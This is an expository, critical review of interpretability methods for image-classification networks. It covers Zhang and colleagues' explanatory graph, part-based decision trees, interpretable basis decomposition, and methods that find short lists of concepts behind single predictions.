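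For the second experiment, the researchers built graphs for all four networks, now trained on CUB's bird images. Human raters looked at the pictures where a node scored highest, and the node's purity is the share they judged to show the same part of the bird.

The number of pictures raters judged depended on the node. The researchers added up the node's scores over all pictures, then took the highest-scoring pictures until their scores made up 30% of the total. Raters would judge 300 pictures for a node that scored equally on 1,000, but only a few for a node that got most of its score from a handful.

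Zhang and colleagues compared the graph's nodes with two simpler ways of reading a filter. One treated all the activity in a filter's feature map as its part, and the other used only the highest peak. They report that the nodes represented explicit object parts, while the raw filters mixed several parts.

This agrees with the patches, but the comparison favours the graph. A layer has many more nodes than filters, so the researchers also averaged purity over only as many nodes as there are filters, choosing the nodes with the highest total scores. In the second layer of the VGG-16 graph, they compared the 512 highest-scoring of 20,480 nodes, or one in 40, with all 512 filters. It would have been fairer to compare the best fortieth of the nodes with the best fortieth of the filters, or all the nodes with all the filters.

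Purity also has the same weakness as the precision score from the 2014 scene study, because a node could be perfectly pure and still miss the beak in most photographs of birds.

A more serious gap is that none of the three experiments tests whether the graph separates the several parts that one filter responds to, which is the purpose of the method. If a filter responded only to eyes, all 40 of its nodes could land on eyes and each would get a perfect purity score, although the graph had separated nothing. To show that the graph splits a filter into a head pattern and a neck pattern, raters would have to compare nodes of the same filter and say whether they mark different parts.

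### Does a node stay in place on the body?

The other measure used on the birds needs no raters. CUB comes with human marks for the position of each bird's head, back and tail. If a node always finds the same part, its distance from each of these landmarks should change little from one bird to the next. The researchers measured the three distances in every test picture, divided them by the picture's diagonal, and averaged their standard deviations:

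$$\text{instability}(V) = \frac{1}{3}\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(d_{\text{head}})} + \sqrt{\mathrm{var}(d_{\text{back}})} + \sqrt{\mathrm{var}(d_{\text{tail}})}\Big).$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the distance from the node's position to the head, and the other two distances are defined in the same way. Lower values are better, but no detector could reach zero. Birds turn their heads and spread their tails, so the distance from the eye to the tail would vary even with a perfect eye detector.

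The comparison was again with raw filters, each placed at its highest activation.

| Network | Raw filters | Graph nodes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.1398 | 0.0638 | 54% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1328 | 0.0848 | 36% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.1346 | 0.0858 | 36% |
| VAE-GAN encoder | 0.1944 | 0.1066 | 45% |

In a picture 224 pixels wide, the VGG-16 figures correspond to a typical wobble of about 44 pixels for a filter and 20 for a node. Two older methods for extracting parts, one from images and one from a network's filters, scored 0.1341 and 0.2291. The graph's advantage is large and holds for every network tested. The ResNet nodes may have done worse than the VGG-16 nodes because the ResNets' top feature maps have only 7 by 7 positions, spaced 32 pixels apart, compared with 14 by 14 in VGG-16.

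It is less clear what we can conclude from these results, because the method optimises something very close to what the score measures. The method favours a steady displacement from the nodes above, both when learning nodes and when placing them. A raw filter is located wherever its activation is highest, so its position was always likely to vary more than a node's.

The choice of examples adds to this. The researchers tested the 500 highest-scoring nodes, using the 20 pictures where each node scored highest. A node scores high when the nodes above it are in their usual arrangement, so these pictures probably show birds in a standard pose. The filters' 20 pictures were the ones with the strongest activations, whatever the pose. Also, 500 nodes are under 1% of the 61,440 in the VGG-16 graph, while 500 filters are about a quarter of the 2,048 in the same four layers.

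The test is still informative, because the method never saw the marks for head, back and tail. If nodes had linked to background patterns, they might have kept steady displacements from one another while their distances to the bird varied. The results count against this, provided the steadiness comes from nodes following the bird rather than keeping fixed positions in the image frame.

Because the researchers cropped the pictures, the nodes' stability could come from where birds sit in the frame rather than from tracking their parts. A "node" could ignore the picture and always answer with the centre of the crop. If its distance to each landmark had a standard deviation of 20 pixels, its instability would be 20/317, or 0.063, the same as that of the VGG-16 nodes. Adding this baseline to the table would have shown whether birds are placed that regularly in their crops. Another useful control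 would give the raw filters the same positional help as the nodes, by making each filter prefer peaks near its own average position. If those filters came close to 0.064, the graph's links would be adding little.

### Finding a head from three examples

In the third experiment, the researchers tested whether the nodes are useful by marking the head in three photographs of each kind of animal and using the graph to find the head in the other photographs.

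They attached the name with an And-Or graph like the one of 2016, but this time its latent patterns were nodes of the finished explanatory graph. Each of the three labelled heads defined one template, for example a head seen from the side. For each template, the method ranked all the nodes by

$$S_V \cdot \mathcal{N}\big(p_V \mid p^*, \sigma^2\big),$$

where $S_V$ is the node's score in the labelled picture, $p_V$ is the place where it landed and $p^*$ is the centre of the labelled head. The spread $\sigma$ is 0.3 times the picture's width, or 67 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide. A node therefore ranks high if it is strongly active and not too far from the head. The method kept the top-ranked nodes and recorded each one's displacement from the head's centre.

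In a new picture, every chosen node votes for a position by adding its recorded displacement to the place where it lands. The average of the votes is the template's estimate:

$$p_{\text{template}} = \operatorname{mean}_V\,\big(p_V + \Delta p_V\big).$$

The method also adds up the scores of each template's nodes and takes its answer from the template with the highest total. The example below shows a vote with invented positions and only three nodes.

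| Node | Where it landed | Recorded displacement | Vote for the head's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | (100, 40) | (+12, +18) | (112, 58) |
| Neck | (140, 95) | (−32, −37) | (108, 58) |
| Jaw, wrongly placed on a fence | (30, 180) | (+60, −50) | (90, 130) |

If the true centre is (110, 58), the first two nodes are almost exactly right, but the third moves the average to (103, 82), an error of 25 pixels. The real method averages far more nodes. On the ImageNet and CUB pictures it kept a tenth of all the nodes, which for a VGG-16 graph is 6,144 per template, and on the Pascal pictures it kept 40%, or 24,576. With that many nodes, one node as far off as the third moves the average by only about a hundredth of a pixel. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why they kept four times as many nodes for Pascal. If they chose the share based on errors on the test pictures, the Pascal result looks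 somewhat better than it should.

The error in the next table is the distance between the predicted and true centres of the head, as a share of the picture's diagonal. "Best outside method" means the best of nine competitors, including the object detector Fast R-CNN, older models that describe an object as an arrangement of parts, and simple classifiers trained on a network's features. All nine used the same three labelled heads.

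| Pictures | Explanatory graph | Best outside method | Part graph of 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 0.086 | 0.233 | 0.092 |
| Pascal, six animals | 0.177 | 0.244 | 0.177 |
| ImageNet, 30 animals | 0.125 | 0.184 | 0.134 |

In the lecture slides *Deep Visual Models with Interpretable Features and Modularized Structures*, Zhang (2019) summarises this as a cut of one third to two thirds in localisation errors. That is roughly right, since errors are 63% lower than with the outside methods on CUB, 32% lower on ImageNet and 27% lower on Pascal.

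Those competitors were weak, though. A method that always guessed the centre of the crop would have an average error of 0.27 if heads were spread evenly over the picture. On CUB, eight of the nine outside methods did worse than that, and Fast R-CNN's error was above 0.4. The researchers' point is that three examples are too few to train a detector, but that also makes the detector easy to beat. The group's own part graph is a more informative comparison. The new graph beat it by 6% on CUB and 7% on ImageNet and tied with it on Pascal. The main gain is in labour, because the researchers can find patterns once, without part labels, and use them for any part later without losing accuracy.

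The graph did worse than at least one outside method in seven of the 37 categories, mostly by small margins, which the averages don't show. On Pascal's cows, its error was 0.258, and five of the nine outside methods did better, the best with 0.220. The other six categories were ImageNet's turtles, dogs, zebras, swine, hippos and elephants. The graph doesn't seem to have a general problem with cows, because it came first on ImageNet's cattle, with 0.185 against 0.201.

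In a stricter test, a predicted box around the head counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

| Pictures | Explanatory graph | Best outside method on average | Categories the graph lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal, six animals | 20.3% | 15.5% | 3 of 6 |
| ImageNet, 30 animals | 39.1% | 31.9% | 12 of 30 |

By this standard, the graph fails on most pictures. On cows it succeeds on 8.2%, against 18.7% for Fast R-CNN. The researchers say that detectors did better "in very few cases", and attribute those cases to the graph estimating only the centre of a part, not its size. That explanation is reasonable, since a centre can be right while the box is too large, but Fast R-CNN alone did better in 12 of the 36 categories.

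So the nodes do carry usable information about where heads are, but the vote could be accurate even if few nodes stand for a single part. With 6,144 nodes voting, many can land on the wrong thing without spoiling the estimate, as long as their errors point in different directions. The spread of 67 pixels also lets in nodes for the neck, the shoulders and anything else that close to the head. The result also covers only heads. Legs and tails move more relative to the body, so they would be a harder test of a method that relies on steady displacements.

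### The links

All three experiments examine only the nodes. Nobody asked raters whether linked nodes belong together, for instance whether the lower node marks an ear whenever the upper one marks a face. The links affect the results only because the method uses them to place the nodes.

The researchers later varied the number of links per node. Graphs with 15 links usually gave better boxes, and graphs with 25 gave smaller distance errors. This helps in choosing a setting, but it doesn't show that the links themselves improve the results. To test that, one would want a graph with no links between layers, in which every node has a fixed expected position, as the top layer's nodes already do. If that graph found heads just as well, most of the 768,000 links would be unnecessary.

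For one graph, built on cats, the researchers also checked the assumption that the distance between a node's position and the position predicted from its upper neighbours follows a bell curve. It generally did, but a reasonable fit was to be expected because the method had already selected the links that fit best.

### A network trained again before it was explained

Some of the order in each graph may come from the extra training on a single kind of animal that preceded it. A network that only has to tell one animal from background is likely to develop filters that respond to the animal's parts wherever they appear. Retraining can change what units respond to, as many units changed their concept when Zhou and colleagues retrained an AlexNet on scenes.

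The comparison with raw filters is still fair in this respect, because the graph and the filters came from the same retrained network. But the retraining weakens the larger claim that the graph reveals the knowledge hidden in a pretrained network. Building graphs for the same animal from the network before and after the extra training, and comparing their instability, would test this directly.

The researchers later trained one VGG-16 to separate six kinds of animal from Pascal's 14 other categories and built a single graph for it. Its nodes usually represented parts that several of the animals share. This is encouraging, because a horse's head and a cow's head are similar and a network could well use one filter for both. But the evidence consists of selected patches, without a purity or instability score, and six animals are still far fewer than 1,000 classes.

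### Does the network use these parts?

A node can reliably mark the beak even when the network classifies the bird by its plumage. Ablation is the usual way to test whether the network relies on the part a node marks, but no experiment on the explanatory graph removes a node or a link and measures the effect on the class score.

The researchers say they left recognition out of their tests because the graph keeps only activations that look like parts, while the network's final layers also use textures, so the graph could hardly match the network at recognition. This is true, but it strengthens the objection. When Achtibat and colleagues studied the Northern Flicker, a woodpecker, the dotted texture of its plumage mattered most to the network's answer. An explanatory graph of that network would probably describe the head in full but leave out the dots.

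The closest thing to a causal measure is a variant the researchers added later, which uses gradients to place the nodes. It multiplies each activation by the gradient of the class score, which estimates how strongly that activation affects the answer, and finds the position where the product is largest. But this doesn't show how much of the class score depends on the positions chosen.

The reconstruction experiment could have tested, with almost no extra work, whether the nodes capture what the network needs to classify an image. The researchers already had feature maps that kept only the activations belonging to the best nodes. Instead of turning those maps into a picture, they could have passed them through the network's remaining layers and read off the class score. A second run would keep the same number of activations, chosen at random from the strongest ones. If the bird score stayed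 high in the first run and fell sharply in the second, the nodes would have captured what the network needs. If it stayed high in both, any strong activations would have been enough.

Such a test would also measure how much information is lost. In his slides, Zhang sets the goal of explaining 70% to 90% of the information in a network and adds that nobody will ever explain all of it accurately. As an illustration, he imagines a layer where 83% of the information represents object parts, 7% represents textures and 10% cannot be interpreted, but no such figures are given for the explanatory graph.

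Two of his later projects address this by adding something to the network. One adds a penalty during training that pushes each filter towards a single part, so that there is no mixture left to separate. The other trains an "explainer" network to reproduce the feature maps of an ordinary one from two sources:

$$x = p\,x_{\text{interpretable}} + (1-p)\,x_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

The first source contains only filters that represent object parts, while the second is unrestricted. Training raises $p$ as far as it can, so its final value measures how much of the layer the object-part filters can reproduce. The 2018 graph has no such measure, although $p$ describes a new network that imitates the original.

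### Other ways to link concepts across layers

The group that designed the explanatory graph made all the measurements of it described here. Other researchers have also tried to link concepts from layer to layer, but they have mostly defined a link differently.

| Method | What a link records | Does the link come from the network's own computation? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory graph, 2018 | Two patterns keep a steady displacement | No |
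| Visual Concept Connectome, 2024 | A higher concept is sensitive to a lower one | Yes |
| ConceptFlow, 2025 | Two concept scores rise and fall together | No |
| SemanticLens, 2025 | One group of neurons depends on another | Yes |

The Visual Concept Connectome, by Matthew Kowal, Richard Wildes and Konstantinos Derpanis, is the most similar to the explanatory graph. It also discovers concepts without part labels and arranges them in layers. It weights each link by using gradients to estimate how a small change towards the lower concept would affect the higher one. If an ear and a face appeared together but the network didn't use the ear to compute the face, the link between them would be weak. The explanatory graph would still link them strongly as long as ears stay in the same place on faces.

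A gradient measures the effect of a small change, so it can be misleading about what would happen if the ear pattern disappeared entirely. But it still provides evidence of an effect, which steady displacement can't. ConceptFlow's correlations raise the same doubt as the explanatory graph's displacements.

Unlike the three newer methods, the explanatory graph records position: a link stores where the ear should be when the face is at a given place. A robot that has to grasp a cup by its handle needs that information. A method could capture both position and causal effect by keeping the graph's displacements, weighting each link by how much switching off the lower node's activations changes the upper node's, and dropping links whose effect is no larger than that of a random activation in the same filter. Running this method on a network without the extra training for each animal would show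 how many of the 768,000 links describe the network and how many describe only the animal.

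## Can either method explain a single prediction briefly?

Network dissection and the explanatory graph both describe what a network responds to across thousands of pictures, but someone who asks why the network called one photograph a bedroom needs a short explanation of that decision. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, say such an explanation should represent the network's operation faithfully and be simple enough for a person to understand.

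Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A list of all 2,048 contributions to a ResNet50's score for "bedroom" is faithful, but nobody could use it. "Because there is a bed" is easy to understand, but the network may have ignored the bed. So an explanation should name only a few items, and those items should account for most of the score. If the network ends in a single linear layer, the share of the score that a list $L$ of units covers is

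$$\text{coverage}(L) = \frac{\sum_{k \in L} w_k^c F_k}{S_c},$$

with the same weights $w_k^c$ and total activations $F_k$ as in the horse example at the start. The share can exceed 100%, because units outside the list may lower the score.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) measures the length of an explanation by its "number of contributing concepts", the average number needed to account for a chosen share of a decision. A value of 5 at 95% means that, on average, five concepts are enough to cover at least 95% of the decision. *FACE* (2025), a method for extracting concepts from a network, tests faithfulness by removing the most important concepts from a layer's activity and measuring how steeply accuracy falls, then adding them to a blank layer and measuring how quickly accuracy recovers. It scores simplicity separately, by how far a few concepts dominate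 the rest.

### How many concepts can people use?

Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people this question in the same 2023 study that compared probe datasets. Their example of an overlong explanation lists 37 weighted concepts for the prediction "bedroom", from +4.2 for a bed to −0.1 for a flower. Sky counts towards a bedroom (+1.3) and a sofa counts against it (−1.3).

Each participant looked at ten photographs. Three groups received a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they saw, while the screen added up a score for each of four scene classes. A fourth group received ten example pictures for each class instead of a list. For the groups with lists, the last column shows how often the highest-scoring class was the one the network had chosen. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

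| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Network's answer predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Ten example pictures | 11.6 s | none shown | 60.0% |

The researchers used only photographs for which the correct ticks would have produced the network's answer, so every error in the first three rows comes from concepts that people missed or wrongly ticked. Longer lists took more time and did not help, and even the shortest list was barely better than the example pictures.

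Participants then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, knowing that the longer ones matched the network more often. About 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32, but that is the longest list many people accepted, and recognition had already dropped between 8 and 16. A target of 8 to 16 concepts therefore seems more realistic for the general public. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers expect that developers looking for faults might tolerate longer lists.

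### Ranking the labelled units

Zhou and colleagues describe a way to explain single predictions in their longer account of network dissection. They trained a linear classifier to recognise 40 human actions from the last hidden units of a ResNet152 trained on scenes. To explain a prediction, they rank the labelled units by their contribution to the predicted action's score, $w_n x_n$ (weight times total activation), then show the labels of the top few and highlight the area of the picture where each unit is most active.

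For a photograph classified as "gardening", the top units were labelled person, arm, plate and potted plant. For "fishing", they were person, tree, river and water. The top units can also suggest why a prediction is wrong. The classifier misclassified another gardening photograph as "cutting vegetables", and the second-ranked unit, labelled "table", was active on the ground.

That is a useful diagnosis, but Zhou and colleagues picked out these pictures and did not test quantitatively how much of the score the displayed units supplied, or whether the answer would change without them. The "plate" label in the gardening picture is also puzzling. The unit may respond to flowerpots or to anything round, and a user who sees only the word can't tell which.

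Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score for "gardening" is 10 and the runner-up is "cutting vegetables" with 8.5.

| Unit | Contribution to "gardening" | Contribution to "cutting vegetables" |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Potted plant | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Arm | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Plate | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| These four together | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| All other units | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Total | 10.0 | 8.5 |

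The four named units supply 34% of the score. If the next units contributed 0.05 each, it would take another 92 to reach 80%, far more than people can use. The four units explain even less of the choice of gardening over cutting vegetables, supplying only 0.3 points of gardening's 1.5-point lead. Two of them, the arm and the plate, favour cutting vegetables.

The arithmetic behind the list is exact, because the classifier does add up these products. The list can still mislead through the units it omits and the names it uses. A short list might work better for some classes, since removing 20 of 512 units left a VGG-16 almost unable to recognise ski resorts. But those 20 units mattered on average over many photographs, and a single photograph may depend on different ones.

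### What the graph returns for one picture

For each photograph, the explanatory graph gives a position and a score for every node, and a VGG-16's graph has about 61,000 nodes. Zhang and colleagues condense these into the heat maps described earlier, one per layer, but the map for the lowest layer still combines 10,240 nodes.

Such a map shows which parts of a horse the method found and where. It doesn't explain why the network answered "horse", because a node's score depends only on activation and position. The graph also never uses the layers that turn activations into an answer. Replacing those layers with ones that treat a horse's head as evidence against "horse" would not change which nodes the graph places or where it places them.

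Naming the nodes would only shorten the output. With a few labelled heads, the And-Or graph can reduce thousands of nodes to the statement that there is a head at a certain place. That statement is brief and probably true, but it doesn't explain why the network gave its answer. In their survey, Zhang and Zhu assign a different model, a decision tree, to explain individual predictions.

### Decision trees over parts

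*Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) introduces the tree, which is meant to show how much each part of an animal adds to the score, as in "a head filter contributes 2.32%".

It needs a modified network, so the researchers add a convolutional layer on top of the existing ones and train it with a penalty that pushes each filter to respond to one part of the animal and otherwise stay inactive. They then name each filter after a part. For birds, they use the nearest of four landmarks: breast, forehead, nape and tail.

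Above these filters are fully connected layers, which again replace negative sums with zero. For any one picture, it is fixed which sums become zero, and the rest of the calculation is linear. The score $y$ is therefore approximately

$$y \approx \sum_d g_d x_d + b,$$

where $x_d$ is the overall activity of filter $d$, $b$ is a constant and $g_d$ is the filter's weight for this picture, which the researchers get from the gradient of the score. The formula is only approximate because it reduces each filter's feature map to one number. Each product $g_d x_d$ is a filter's contribution, and adding up the products for all the head filters gives the contribution of the head.

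The weights differ from picture to picture. For example, the network may recognise a standing bird mainly by its head and a flying one by its wings. The tree groups pictures with similar weights. Every training picture of a bird starts as a separate leaf. The method then merges nodes two at a time, balancing a smaller tree against how well it still separates birds from other pictures. Each merged node has one shared set of weights and leaves out filters that matter little. Merging stops when it no longer improves this balance.

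To explain a new picture, the method starts at the top of the tree and repeatedly moves to the branch whose weights are most like the picture's own. The explanations become more specific further down the tree. This table is for a VGG-16 trained to tell pictures of birds from other pictures. The fit compares the tree's estimate of each filter's contribution with the true contribution, and 1 is a perfect match.

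| Level of the tree | Nodes | Fit of the filters' contributions | Accuracy of the tree's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 5 | 0.21 | 91.5% |
| 10th | 64 | 0.28 | 88.3% |
| 100th | 430 | 0.37 | 88.9% |
| Leaves | one per picture | 1.00 | 85.3% |

The leaves fit perfectly because each one stores a picture's own weights for every filter. The five general explanations near the top separate birds from other pictures fairly well, compared with 96.5% for the network itself, but poorly identify which filters were responsible. The fit at that level was better for the other three networks tested, between 0.33 and 0.47.

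Contributions look much more accurate when added up by part. The average error for the four bird parts is 1.3% of the score at the second level and falls only to 0.9% at the hundredth level. Errors for different filters of the same part may partly cancel. So the short explanation may be good enough for a reader who only wants to know how much the tail mattered.

Zhang and colleagues call the tree an approximate explanation, because filters sometimes respond to the wrong part and the nodes leave out minor filters. The tree also explains a network that the researchers have altered and retrained. The penalty doesn't work with the skip connections of ResNets, so the tree wouldn't suit most of the newer networks in this literature. The researchers also tested the tree only on whether a picture shows a bird, which is easier to explain than why a bird is a woodpecker and not a jay.

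### Splitting a class into named concepts

Interpretable basis decomposition, the method that Zhou, Sun and colleagues proposed in 2018, gives names to directions instead of units. It has three steps.

The first step finds a direction for each of 660 concepts, which are objects and parts from Broden. A classifier for each concept learns to tell positions on it from positions elsewhere, using the activity of the network's last convolutional layer. The classifier's weights, centred and scaled to length one, form the concept vector $q_c$.

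The second step expresses a class as a combination of concepts. The network's weights for class $k$ also form a vector, $w_k$, and the method splits it into

$$w_k = s_1 q_1 + \dots + s_n q_n + r,$$

where $r$ is the remainder that the concepts can't express. It adds concepts one at a time, always the one that leaves the smallest remainder. The coefficients $s_i$ must be positive, because people find "hedge" easier to understand than "not a sofa".

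The third step applies the split to a picture. If $a$ is the layer's output, averaged over all positions, the score is

$$w_k^T a + b_k = s_1 q_1^T a + \dots + s_n q_n^T a + r^T a + b_k.$$

Each concept's term is its contribution to the score and has its own heat map. The remaining term, $r^T a$, is the part of the score not assigned to any named concept.

Suppose a layer has two units and the class weights are (3, 4). If the only concept has the vector (1, 0), the weights split into 3 times that vector and a remainder of (0, 4). A picture with activity (2, 1) scores 6 + 4 = 10, and the concept supplies 60% of that. A picture with activity (1, 1.75) scores 3 + 7 = 10, but the concept supplies only 30%. The same list of concepts can therefore explain one picture well and another badly, even when the class and the score are the same.

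For a photograph of a topiary garden, a garden of clipped bushes, the method gave this breakdown.

| Item | Share of the score |
|---|---|
| Hedge | 21.0% |
| Palm | 7.6% |
| Tail | 6.6% |
| Brush | 5.7% |
| Sculpture | 5.2% |
| Sheep | 4.5% |
| Flower | 3.4% |
| Remainder | 46.0% |

Seven concepts cover 54% of the score, which is respectable for such a short list. "Tail" and "sheep" look like mistakes, but they may come from bushes clipped into animal shapes. In a living room, wall, sofa and table supplied 40% of the score, and the remainder supplied another 40%.

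These pictures had smaller remainders than most. The mean remainder for a ResNet50 trained on scenes was 65.9%, which the researchers take to mean that the 660 concepts leave most of the network's behaviour unexplained. They add that a longer list of concepts might not help, since some features a network uses may not match any human concept.

The method's terms always add up to the whole score once the remainder is included, but the same is true of any set of vectors, including random ones with invented names. The exact sum shows only that the algebra is correct. The hedge term is good evidence that the network responds to hedges only if the hedge vector represents hedges well. There is reason to doubt that such vectors do, because Ramaswamy and colleagues found that many of the concepts this method picks are harder to learn than the classes they explain.

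Zhou, Sun and colleagues showed online workers pairs of explanations for the same prediction, each with up to four heat maps, and asked which seemed more reasonable. One of the methods compared was the 2017 recipe of ranking labelled units, so this study is the closest there is to a test of that recipe. For each network and each pair of methods, at least 40 workers made 200 comparisons. On average, they preferred the new method to both the labelled units and plain heat maps in all four networks tested. One worker rejected the labelled units for a locker room because they showed "features that are not attributes of a locker room".

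That comment shows that the ratings measure how well the concepts seem to fit the scene. A network might use something that doesn't belong in a locker room, and a faithful explanation would have to include it. The method found such cases in a VGG-16, where an airplane concept contributed to a correct prediction of "crosswalk" and a sofa concept to a correct prediction of "market".

In a second experiment, which had a better standard of comparison, workers saw two networks' explanations of the same answer and judged which network was more reasonable. With the new method, they could tell from a single picture that a ResNet50 was better than an AlexNet, a VGG-16 or a ResNet18. They rated a ResNet50 and its mirror image about equal, as they should have. But they judged about as well with Grad-CAM, which gives only a heat map. The names made explanations more convincing but did little to help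 people pick the better network.

### Adding features that have no name

The remainder in interpretable basis decomposition is as large and complicated as the original layer. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, tried to make it small enough to inspect. They first predict the network's answer from human labels of what is in the picture, with a penalty that keeps the list of labels short. They then add a few unnamed features to predict the answers that the labels get wrong. The resulting class scores are

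$$W_A^T A(x) + V^T U f(x).$$

$A(x)$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which labelled things are present, and $W_A$ holds their weights, which can be negative. $f(x)$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer. $U$ reduces it to a few numbers, and $V$ holds each class's weights for those numbers.

The researchers tested this on a ResNet18 trained on scenes. The last column gives a linear model's agreement with the network when the linear model could use all of $f(x)$.

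| Task | Labels kept | Agreement using labels only | Agreement with unnamed features added | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | 6 | 95.7% | not needed | 97.7% |
| 16 kinds of scene | 29 | 46.2% | over 75% with 8 features | 78.0% |

For the easy task, six labels are enough: sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling. With 16 kinds of scene, the labels fail on more than half of the pictures. They correctly predict 99% of the network's "home or hotel" answers, but none of its answers in seven other categories. The eight unnamed features recover most of the loss. Some of them seem to have a meaning, such as castle-like buildings, but a person has to look at pictures to identify it.

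These figures measure how often two models give the same answer, so they aren't comparable with shares of a score. *ELUDE* quotes 65.9% as the proportion that interpretable basis decomposition explains, but the original paper gives it as the proportion left unexplained. Agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because a rule that answers "outdoor" whenever there is sky would nearly always agree with a network that relied on brightness.

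One of the group's own experiments shows that this risk is real. The researchers applied the method to a concept bottleneck model, a network that scores a list of labelled concepts and then works out the class from those scores, so its weights for each concept are known. For each bird species, they compared the ten most important concepts in their explanation with the ten most important in the model, and on average only two were the same. Human labels alone predicted 29.4% of the model's answers, even though its designers had built it to use those concepts. One reason is that the model uses finely graded scores, while human labels are only yes or no.

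The method also needs human labels for every picture it explains, so it is better suited to studying a network on a labelled collection than to answering a question about a new photograph.

### The shortest list that keeps the answer

Several recent methods look for the smallest set of items that preserves the network's answer, instead of trying to account for most of the score. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) uses a procedure that programmers use to find the part of an input that crashes a program. It sets groups of units to zero, starting with large groups, and discards a group if the answer stays the same. It stops when removing any one of the remaining units would change the answer. On 2,000 ImageNet pictures and eight networks, heat maps made from the remaining units beat seven other methods in 15 of 18 averaged comparisons.

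Such a set can be very short and still explain little of the prediction. In the gardening example, if these were the only two classes, the potted-plant unit would be enough on its own, because it gives gardening 0.9 points and cutting vegetables 0.1. The person unit would also be enough, with 1.2 against 1.1. Each is a minimal set, but they cover only 9% and 12% of the score, respectively, and suggest different reasons. Khadka and colleagues acknowledge that there can be several minimal sets, and their method returns one that isn't necessarily the smallest.

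Part of the problem is that setting all other units to zero removes the evidence for rival classes too. Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, require the chosen units to guarantee the answer whatever values the others take. If all activations lie between 0 and 1, a set $S$ guarantees the winning class against a rival when

$$\delta + \sum_{q \in S} x_q \Delta_q + \sum_{q \notin S} \min(0, \Delta_q) > 0.$$

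$\Delta_q$ is the unit's weight for the winning class minus its weight for the rival, and $\delta$ is the winning class's constant minus the rival's. The last sum assumes the worst case for units outside the set, where those that favour the rival are fully active and the rest are inactive.

The potted-plant unit alone would fail this test if, for example, the arm and plate units were at half their maximum activation in the picture. At that level they favour cutting vegetables by 0.6 points, and at full activation by 1.2, which is more than the plant unit's lead of 0.8. The guarantee is therefore much stronger, but it generally requires a longer list. It also requires activations with an upper limit, which most convolutional networks don't have. For those networks, Hoarau and colleagues suggest estimating limits from sample pictures, which weakens the guarantee. They tested the method on a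 small task with cats, dogs and birds. They acknowledge that hidden units rarely match concepts people would recognise.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) applies the same idea to named concepts. One kind of explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the answer if left unchanged. The other is a minimal set whose addition or removal changes the answer, which comes closer to explaining why the network predicted gardening rather than cutting vegetables. Checking every combination of the other concepts would take too long, so the method assumes that adding a concept never moves the network away from its original answer. The plate in the example could break that assumption, because it favours the other class.

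It is also easy to pass a test that only checks whether the network keeps its answer. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) compares four ways of finding concepts in a network that diagnoses eye diseases from photographs of the retina. All four scored 0.98 when the researchers put the most important concepts back into a blank layer. When they removed those concepts instead, the scores ranged from 0.455 to 0.954, where higher is better. A set of concepts can be enough to produce the answer even when the network has plenty of other evidence for it.

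The best of the four methods uses a model trained on pictures and text to tie its concepts to words. Without that link, accuracy stayed the same, but the removal score fell from 0.902 to 0.507 in another test. An explanation can therefore name its concepts and still be faithful. Keeping it short is harder, since adding more concepts per class improved the removal score but made the explanation of each picture harder to read. The researchers chose 25 concepts per class, which is within the limit of 32 but more than most participants in the human study wanted.

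Other results suggest that about ten concepts can account for much of a decision. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) builds one dictionary of concepts for several networks. It then trains a linear classifier for each network and compares the answers from the top ten concepts with those from the whole dictionary. They agreed for 62–88% of pictures, depending on the network. With the top ten concepts removed, the answer still agreed for 26–48%, so for many pictures the remaining concepts were enough to produce the same answer. These figures measure faithfulness to the dictionary, which only approximates the network.

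Networks can also be built to give short explanations. Predictions in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) typically depend on about ten active concepts. *FaCT* (2025) reports how many concepts it takes to cover 80% of the positive contributions to a class score. This number is much smaller than the total number of concepts active in the picture, because different classes use different concepts. Networks that allowed more active concepts were also more accurate, so brevity involves a trade-off here too.

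*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) explains a prediction from an ordinary pretrained network by finding a small set of features whose contributions reproduce the network's answer. It then changes the picture to check which visual patterns those features depend on. A few features were enough for each prediction, in both convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on ImageNet. In a study with 465 participants, these explanations helped people understand the networks significantly better than two established concept methods did. The features that were active most often were not always selected, so a unit's label and activity are not enough to show that it belongs in the explanation.
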